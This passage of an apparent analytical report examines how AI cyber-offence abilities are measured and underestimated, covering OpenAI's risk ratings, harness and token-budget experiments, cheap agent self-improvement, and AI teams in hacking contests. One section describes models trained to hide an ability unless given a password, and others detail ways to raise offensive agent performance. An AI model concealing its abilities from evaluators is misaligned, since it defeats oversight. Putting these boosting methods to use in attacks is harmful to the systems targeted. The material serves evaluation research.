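The high-school scores played no part in at least three of those ratings. In a footnote to the cards for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI states that the high-school subset "is not used in any risk evaluations", so underelicitation on the high-school tasks alone would not have undermined the ratings. The collegiate and professional scores mattered more. When OpenAI re-scored o1-preview, its collegiate score rose from 0% to 25% and its professional score from 7.3% to 16%, but its rating stayed at Low. Two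 months later, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) gave a Medium rating to deep research, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and the cards since then have focused on whether a model reaches High. OpenAI defines High cyber capability as removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the ability to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery.

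The o3 and o4-mini system card was the first under the revised framework. OpenAI called the CTF scores likely "lower bounds" and still found that neither model met the High threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a lower bound can show that a model has an ability, but ruling one out requires an upper bound. If 59% on professional tasks is a lower bound, the true ability could be 60% or 95%.

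OpenAI had better evidence from its cyber range, a simulated network in which the model had to chain many steps to reach a goal. It ran each scenario with no help, with a rough plan of the attack, and with partial code for the solution. Both o3 and o4-mini failed even with the plan and succeeded only with the code. Failure with the plan is stronger evidence of inability than a low score without help, because it shows that the model wasn't only missing the right idea. The harness or the length of the runs could still have caused the failures.

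Later results showed both weaknesses. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, failed the easiest scenario in all 16 trials, but succeeded once in the 30 trials that OpenAI ran for the GPT-5 card. If its true success rate was one in 30, all 16 trials would fail about 58% of the time. In the same tests, the small gpt-5-thinking-mini clearly beat the larger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI thinks this was because the larger model typically made shorter runs. The larger model's result may therefore reflect when it stopped more than what it could do.

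### The end of the school levels

OpenAI announced in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it would focus on professional CTFs, citing rising capabilities and its investment in more rigorous benchmarks. Its written discussion of GPT-5's results in August had already covered only the collegiate and professional levels. OpenAI thus stopped reporting results by school level about a year after Palisade declared that models had passed the high-school level.

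OpenAI's remaining CTF score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI had rebuilt the task set in July with more recent challenges and removed trivial ones, so the 27% can't be compared directly with o3's 59% on professional tasks in April. OpenAI found GPT-5 comparable to o3 on CTFs, so the new tasks presumably cut o3's own score by about half.

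The rise to 76% is probably real, but it partly reflects an ability to work on a task for longer. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better score to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep track of its work across several context windows. Earlier models could fail a task simply because they ran out of context.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold. It argued that CTFs test isolated skills along predefined attack paths, and that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and the clutter of a real network. It therefore considered excelling at all its tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. This is a sound reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it also keeps a model below the threshold until someone builds a more realistic test.

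### From "not shown" to "cannot rule out"

In December 2025, OpenAI said it would start planning and testing as if each new model could reach High for cybersecurity, according to TechInformed. That month it still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold but expected models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High, though the company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level.

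In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with the High safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model met all of the company's "canary thresholds", or warning levels, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. The model passed 11 of 15 cyber range scenarios. One of the four it failed required evading a defensive system.

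The tests and their stated limitations had changed little since November, but OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof. It had previously kept a model below High when its tests did not demonstrate the capability. Now strong scores were enough to trigger safeguards unless OpenAI could show that the capability was absent. The new rule is much better suited to test scores, which are only lower bounds on capability, but an underelicited model might still score too low to trigger safeguards.

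A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no person helping, it can produce working zero-day exploits at every level of severity for many well-protected critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

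On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites no CTF scores. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

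Underelicitation doesn't weaken this kind of evidence, because if a model has produced a working attack on a well-defended product, better elicitation could only show that it is even more capable. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. AISI's later test on its hardest simulated network supports the rating.

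### What outsiders can check

A developer can run tests that few others can. It can try a model months before release, remove the training that makes it refuse, and use its knowledge of how the model learned to call tools. It can also retrain the model to be a better hacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes doing this with gpt-oss. METR, an outside evaluator, gave its lack of information about o1's tool formats as one reason to think its results were too low. It also had less than a week, from September 3 to September 9, 2024, to test the o1-preview version it received.

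However, outsiders can't judge how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI says its elicitation methods include custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", which doesn't show how much of each it used for a given score. Two results from 2025 suggest that its tests of GPT-5 missed a good deal of the model's hacking ability. XBOW (2025), which builds an automated security-testing tool, reported that its platform more than doubled GPT-5's performance. XBOW has a product to promote, but Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade, found that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of the human competitors in an elite live contest.

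Government institutes provided a more independent check on o1. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges in the US AI Safety Institute's tests, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. In AISI's tests, o1 solved 36% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level. These figures are close to OpenAI's 46% for high-school tasks, but the tasks were different, so the results are only loosely comparable. Similar scores could also mean that all three teams missed the same abilities. Independent tests protect against selective reporting by developers, but they don't reveal abilities that only untried elicitation methods would bring out.

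## Experiments that vary the harness and the computing budget

Between OpenAI system cards, the model changed, and sometimes the tasks and the harness did too, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. To measure underelicitation, a tester has to keep the model and tasks the same and change only the setup. Two Google researchers did this in June 2024, half a year before Palisade's paper. Others have since varied the token budget, the prompt and the amount of further training.

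### Project Naptime

Earlier in 2024, Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some of the tests, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which input too long for its reserved space spills into neighbouring memory. The best model scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and, in their present state, were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

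Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with a single string that would break it. The prompt left no room for reasoning. The model also could not run the program or correct a near miss, whereas professional vulnerability researchers guess, test and revise many times.

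Glazunov and Brand tested models in a harness called Naptime, which let a model write out its reasoning, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for exact calculations, and use a debugger to watch the program as it ran. The model could take up to 16 steps. When it reported success, the harness automatically checked whether the program had failed in the required way. Glazunov and Brand ran up to 20 independent attempts per task because they had found that models were bad at exploring several ideas within one attempt.

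These are their results for GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models:

| Test | Bare answer, 1 attempt | Bare answer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original tasks | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, corrected tasks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the harness improved GPT-4 Turbo's score far more than repetition did. Twenty answers without the harness raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, while a single attempt in Naptime reached 0.71. Even the 0.20 overstates the benefit of repetition, because every success without the harness earned only half credit. The test gave this credit for any input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range, and the model's guesses varied enough in length to hit that range occasionally.

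Google's claim of an improvement of "up to 20x" compares Naptime's score of 1.00, which took several attempts, with the 0.05 that Meta had reported for a single attempt. When both setups get 20 attempts, the improvement is fivefold. Naptime also combined reasoning, tools and feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped most.

The memory corruption tests asked the model to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's headline score in Naptime was 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs accidentally included a function that halted the program whenever it read an unexpected character. Triggering it counted as a crash and took little skill. When they removed the function and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put it ahead. The correction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 21 points in Naptime but by only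 10 points when the model gave 20 answers without the harness, because a harness that is better at finding solutions is also better at finding unintended ones.

On the corrected tasks, repetition alone added only 0.06 to the bare-answer score, as did Naptime in a single attempt, but together they added 0.29. A likely reason is that a model mostly repeats itself when it answers the same question 20 times without feedback, but learns something different each time if it can run the program.

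The original score was low partly because of the grading. Memory errors don't always make a program crash, so Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it detects a memory error. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on the corrected tasks rose from 0.12 to 0.26, with the same prompt and still no tools for the model. Meta's grading had probably failed to count about half of the model's successes. The table uses the improved grading for the memory corruption tests.

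The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests didn't say that the model had to exploit a flaw, so the tests partly measured whether a model could guess what the tester wanted. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to say so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts in Naptime.

Glazunov and Brand showed that Meta's test had badly underelicited the models, but they largely shared Meta's view of the practical risk. They wrote that models still had to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. In a test like this one, the program always has a flaw and the model always knows where its input goes, whereas much of real security research consists of working out where to look.

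### Larger token budgets

When Glazunov and Brand raised Naptime's limit from 16 steps per attempt to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original memory corruption tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.76 with 20 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts to 40 instead, which took roughly the same extra computing, raised the score only to 0.68.

Most models of the next year or so soon stopped benefiting from longer attempts, because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, this changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, each gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.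 Both used compaction to keep long attempts going.

Both groups of models improved, and the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Single attempts were fairly cheap, averaging about $10 at AISI and never exceeding $60, though some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. Testing becomes expensive because it involves running many tasks many times.

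The comparison is more informative than the trend Irregular published a few months earlier in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Success on Irregular's hardest tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year, but both the models and the harness changed over that period. The March study used the same type of harness for older and newer models, so the newer models' larger gains probably came from the models. AISI cautions that it can't precisely separate the two effects, and that its samples were too small to give exact success rates.

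### The log-linear curve

A tester can get the score for every budget from one experiment by letting each attempt run to the highest limit and recording when it succeeds. The score at 2 million tokens is then the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may be wrong if the model knows its limit and plans accordingly.

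AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If s(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T₀ is a starting budget and b is the gain per doubling, then

s(T) = s(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), and the success rate rises by 25 percentage points, so b is about 5.4 points per doubling.

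The first 5.4-point gain took an extra 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last, from 25 million to 50 million, took an extra 25 million. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. Extended downward, the trend reaches zero at about 1 million tokens. A tester who stopped there might report that the model couldn't do these tasks at all, even though it succeeded almost a third of the time with 50 million.

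The computing budget can strongly affect a score even when it isn't tiny. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, warns that a score on the Cybench hacking benchmark reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

The rise is probably steady because the tasks in a test differ greatly in length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares how long a skilled person takes to solve a task with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens needed is roughly proportional to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Each doubling of the budget therefore lets models solve another group of somewhat longer tasks. On a benchmark of uniformly short tasks, such as InterCode-CTF,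 the curve should flatten early.

The most detailed evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at AISI, and the paper reuses AISI's data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The performance of all ten models was still improving at that limit.

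However, their definition of "still improving" is lenient. A model qualifies if its success rate rises by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling, which is equivalent to 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two additional successes in that range are enough. The result shows that no model had completely stopped improving, but some of the remaining gains could be very small. AISI later reported that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

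McFadyen and colleagues also distinguished newer models' higher success rates from their lower token use. The estimated chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty in at least two of its five attempts rose by 49 percentage points from the oldest of the ten models to the newest. On the tasks that models could solve, the newest needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. The newer models therefore achieved more with a small budget and could also use a large one to solve harder tasks.

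The best way to use a large budget is less clear. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones of the same total length, but only on benchmarks outside hacking. The closest of these to a CTF is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With a total of 10 million tokens, ten short attempts solved 72% of its tasks on average and one long attempt solved 66%. Below about 5 million tokens, the single attempt was better because the short ones ended before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and one of the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse when it was split.

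### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI measures progress in hacking by the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. It also reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

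All of these figures come from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but keeps the limit because it makes results comparable over time and because, without it, the best models solve too many tasks for a horizon to be calculated. A low limit is sensible for comparing models, but the results are unsuitable for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve.

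In July, AISI estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, and one recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate both current ability and the speed of progress.

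The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the estimate probably extends beyond the tasks AISI had tested. People had attempted just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and experts had estimated the lengths of the rest. The 2-hour figure is puzzling because, in May, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. AISI may have taken the figure from a trend line through several models, or failures on shorter tasks may have pulled the estimate down.

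A 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If the models had failed only because they ran out of tokens, AISI's relationship between tokens and human time would predict an increase of at least 20-fold. Either the models were also failing long tasks for other reasons, or the suite had too few long tasks to show the full increase.

### Cost per success

A higher success rate may not be worth the money. Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, the cost per success is $200.

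The measure depends on when each attempt has to stop. The invented example below shows 100 attempts at the same task. Successful attempts end early, so they use less than the limit.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 | $195 | $39 |
| $10 | 40 | $800 | $20 |
| $50 | 45 | $3,100 | $69 |

The lowest limit stops most attempts before the model can finish, and at the highest limit most of the money goes to attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that testers look for the low point, where they can estimate capability without overspending.

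This is good advice for estimating what an attack would cost, but the model can still succeed at budgets past the low point. In the example, raising the limit from $10 to $50 produces five more successes at $460 each. A criminal with thousands of possible targets would stop at $10 and try another target, while someone with one valuable target would pay the $460. A tester who wants to know whether the model can do a task at all should also continue past the low point, especially since some tasks may have no successes before it.

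### Self-improvement for less than $36

An attacker can also use computing power to improve the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much someone could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for less than $36 in rental costs. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely downloadable model, and had no help from human experts or stronger models.

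The study used 90 tasks from InterCode-CTF and reserved 36 of them for the final test, a precaution Palisade had not taken. The original agent solved 58% of the reserved tasks in one attempt with up to 20 turns. Within the $36 budget, the best method raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, or at least 23 percentage points.

The best method was to have the model revise its own prompt. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of its actions and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The harness added these notes to the next prompt. Wei and colleagues conclude that this method carries the highest risk of those they tested.

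Revising the prompts, however, worked only slightly better than simply trying again. After five rounds, the agent with revised prompts still failed 8.0 of the 36 tasks on average, and the agent that repeated its attempts failed 8.9. After ten rounds, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0. Ten ordinary attempts therefore raised the success rate from 58% to about 81%, so nearly all of the headline 40% gain is the difference between pass@1 and pass@10.

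Wei and colleagues tried three ways to improve the first attempt, for cases where an attacker gets only one chance. Increasing the number of turns helped only up to 40.

They also tried self-training. The agent attempted each of the 54 practice tasks once, and they trained the model on its 33 successful attempts. They report that the retrained model beat the original on the reserved tasks, however many attempts were allowed. But their appendix lists an average of 16.8 failures per run for the retrained model and 16.2 for the original, so the benefit for a first attempt is doubtful. Longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

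Finally, they had the model redesign its own harness, which cut the average number of failures from 16.2 to 13.2. The original agent had failed 2.9 tasks per run because the harness couldn't parse its replies, and the redesigned one failed none for that reason, so better formatting could account for nearly the whole improvement. The output format also mattered in Palisade's ablation study.

These gains are a minimum, because Wei and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and very little money. OpenAI put far more effort into the reinforcement learning it applied to gpt-oss. But the results from Wei and colleagues give little support to the idea that an attacker with $36 should spend it on training, since repeated attempts worked almost as well as any other method.

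### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

None of these experiments can show how much ability was still hidden, because nobody knew how well the models could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a known ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without using the password and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password.

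This requires distinguishing between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, provided the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, the sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a flaw was legitimate elicitation.

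The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also recovered hidden ability in others. For instance, models trained on maths problems recovered their coding ability.

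When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's hacking ability by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, so the result may have been too low. The same problem would arise if a model became better at hacking than the people writing its examples.

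Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which CTFs provide, but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, but it worked much less well in maths when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The locked model almost never answered correctly in that case, so the training had almost nothing to reward. The same problem arises when a model fails a hacking task on every attempt, which is when a tester most wants to know whether an ability is hidden.

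These results may not apply directly to hacking tests. The models were small by today's standards, the tasks didn't involve breaking into anything, and the models had been specially trained in the ability that was later hidden, which may have made it easier to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in tiny models from the start of training rather than afterwards, recovery took two to four times as many examples. The experiments also didn't measure what a model could gain from better tools or a better harness, which made the largest difference in Project Naptime.

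### Where extra effort stops paying

A better setup helps only if the model can use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on Meta's buffer overflow tests with 20 answers given without Naptime, and 0.21 with 20 attempts in Naptime. In Naptime, a model has to request code, write a working script, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand say that smaller models rarely got through all of these steps without a mistake.

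The same happened when Wei and colleagues gave Qwen more turns on harder benchmarks. On Cybench's 40 tasks, raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 cut the average number of failures only from 38.0 to 37.5. Half as many attempts ended because the agent ran out of turns, but more ended because it stopped writing commands in the right format or filled its context window. Someone who looked only at the failures at 10 turns could have wrongly concluded that the agent needed more turns.

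More computing also does little for a model that has chosen the wrong approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models' scores on a range of tests. On an easy maths test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tests, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their original plan when they needed a different one. Similarly, one of Wei and colleagues' hacking agents began repeating itself on the fifth turn and continued until it reached the 60-turn limit.

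Hacking may benefit so much from larger computing budgets because agents get feedback on their attempts. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

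A score that stops rising with more attempts doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On the corrected memory corruption tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without a harness, whether it had ten attempts or twenty, but it scored 0.55 in the Naptime harness.

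## Comparisons with people: live competitions and a trial with novices

In live hacking competitions, human teams and AI agents work on the same puzzles at the same time, which allows a comparison with people that a model's test score alone does not. The puzzles are also new, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

### Claude at picoCTF

In March 2025, three months after Palisade's paper, Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF, the competition that had supplied the InterCode-CTF puzzles. According to Anthropic, Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges and finished 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%.

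Anthropic gives no separate rank against school teams, but a rough worst case can be estimated. If about 30% of the teams came from middle and high schools, matching the schools' share of participants in 2026, there were about 3,100 school teams. Even if all 296 teams ahead of Claude were school teams, Claude would still have beaten about 90% of the school teams, or about 85% of those that solved something. This is better evidence for the high-school claim than Palisade's 95% because it compares a model with real entrants on fresh puzzles.

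Claude had some human help, and the researcher who discussed puzzles with it in the chat window may have given it useful hints. But Claude made its slowest progress during those discussions, so human insight probably doesn't explain its rank.

Claude did worse in harder contests. In April 2025 it solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for DEF CON CTF, one of the most difficult competitions in the world. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. In June Claude entered an invitation-only contest for about 180 teams from technology companies. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in the next two days, and finished 39th.

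Anthropic also entered Claude in two contests in which student teams defend a network against human attackers. Claude placed 10th of 28 in the first and 6th of 9 in the second, and some of its failures had little to do with security. One server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters at every login. The animation filled Claude's context window, the harness replaced the history with a summary, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log in. In the first contest, the researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated version of its tool for running commands.

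### AI vs. Humans

A week after picoCTF opened, Palisade and the training platform Hack The Box held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans, with 20 tasks and $7,500 in prizes. All the tasks were in cryptography or reverse engineering, and entrants could solve them on their own machines. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* explains that Palisade wanted to make it easy for AI teams to take part, so the contest left out tasks in which an agent has to break into a remote system.

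Palisade set the difficulty so that its ReAct&Plan agent, the design from the December paper, would solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. The table also gives the results of a second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, which began five days after the first ended.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
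| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade's ReAct&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade's Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

The organisers disagree slightly about the field of competitors. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 tasks each.

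The ranks are hard to interpret because the tasks were too easy for the best entrants. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 tasks, and CAI came 20th. The task that no AI agent solved was also the hardest for people, with about 14% of human teams solving it. Speed alone determined the order of the teams that solved 19. Anthropic's entry, presumably the one listed as FCT, started 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have beaten all the other AI teams if it had started on time.

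The agents took very different amounts of work to build. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness. The builder of Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for EnIGMA and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Palisade's second entry was unmodified Claude Code with a prompt about solving CTFs. Each of the three solved 19 tasks, so by March 2025 a tester could get an excellent result on tasks like these with very little engineering. The 500 hours might have made a visible difference if there had been more hard tasks.

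ReAct&Plan had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, yet three months later a lightly prompted commercial product solved five more tasks than it did. The agents may have used different models, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. But an evaluator who used only ReAct&Plan would have reported 70%, when the commercial product reached 95% with almost no extra effort.

### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse is an annual Hack The Box contest with a much wider range of tasks. In 2025 it drew 8,129 human teams. Two AI teams entered four agents, and their results varied far more than before. CAI solved 20 of the 62 tasks, and the best of Palisade's three agents solved 5.

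About two-thirds of the tasks, or roughly 41, required interacting with external machines. Palisade had not designed its harness for this, so its agents had no real chance at those tasks, however capable the models were. ReAct&Plan solved two of the other 21 or so. It had solved 14 of 20 tasks the week before, so these were presumably also harder or less familiar.

Palisade's entries solved at most 8% of the tasks, while CAI solved 32%, so Palisade's results alone would have understated what agents could do. CAI and Palisade's Claude Code had each solved 19 tasks in the earlier contest, so a better model is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Palisade knew the problem of underelicitation well and had criticised other teams for it, but its own agents couldn't attempt most of the tasks.

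CAI's own score was also too low, because Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI and sells security products, ran it for only about three hours of a contest lasting several days. CAI was in 22nd place when it stopped, according to Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, and dropped to 859th as other teams kept working.

The 22nd place is misleading in the other direction. Agents start fast and can work on many tasks in parallel, while people need time to read, divide the work and sleep. In a later contest on industrial control systems, CAI was first after seven hours but finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute such drops to planned pauses, but in that contest CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours, almost four hours before the team paused it, because it had run out of tasks it could solve. Claude similarly fell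 from fourth to 39th place in the technology companies' contest.

### Which teams to count

Palisade reports that CAI finished in the top 10% of teams in Cyber Apocalypse, or the top 21% of teams that solved at least one task. Many teams register for a free contest and never submit a correct flag, so an agent that solves one easy puzzle ranks above all of them. The table gives each rank as a percentage of all teams and of teams that solved at least one task, and lower is better.

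| Entrant | Rank | Share of all teams | Share of teams with a solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, picoCTF | 297 | 2.8% of 10,460 | 4.5% of 6,533 |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20 | 5.0% of 403 | 12.7% of 158 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | 10.6% of 8,129 | 21.5% of 3,994 |
| ReAct&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 3,199 | 39% of 8,129 | 80% of 3,994 |

ReAct&Plan solved two of 62 tasks, which put it ahead of about 60% of registered teams but in the bottom fifth of teams that solved at least one task.

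Counting only the teams that solved a task isn't necessarily fairer than counting every registered team, because it leaves out teams that tried and failed. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 1,337 human teams registered for NeuroGrid, a contest held in November 2025, of which 958 attempted a task and 441 solved one. Counting only successful teams would therefore exclude 517 teams that tried and failed, along with 379 that never attempted a task. The number of teams that attempted a task is a better denominator, but organisers seldom publish it.

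### How Palisade estimated the one-hour horizon

A rank depends on who else enters, so Palisade also used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a 50% time horizon, following a method from METR. The method needs two facts about each task: how long people take and whether the AI solved it. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, increases:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

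When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. The other constant, β, sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent has a 25% chance on a three-hour task and a 75% chance on a 20-minute one.

Palisade found a horizon of about one hour. It took the human times from Hack The Box, which measures the median participant's time from first opening a task's files, or starting its container, to submitting the flag.

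This measure has errors in both directions. The clock keeps running while someone eats, sleeps or works on another puzzle, which makes tasks seem longer than they are. People who give up never submit a flag, so the times for difficult tasks come from the strongest entrants, which makes those tasks seem shorter. Palisade describes the result as an hour of effort for a median participant, but the graph behind it is based on the top 1% of human teams, who can do more in an hour. Using other groups of teams gave estimates of the same order of magnitude.

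The agents' handicaps probably also made the estimate too low, because the best agent stopped after three hours and the others could barely attempt two-thirds of the tasks. "About an hour" is therefore a rough minimum for March 2025. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Those estimates come from a different set of 291 tasks, so it is uncertain how much the horizon has grown since 2025.

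### Human teams and AI-assisted teams

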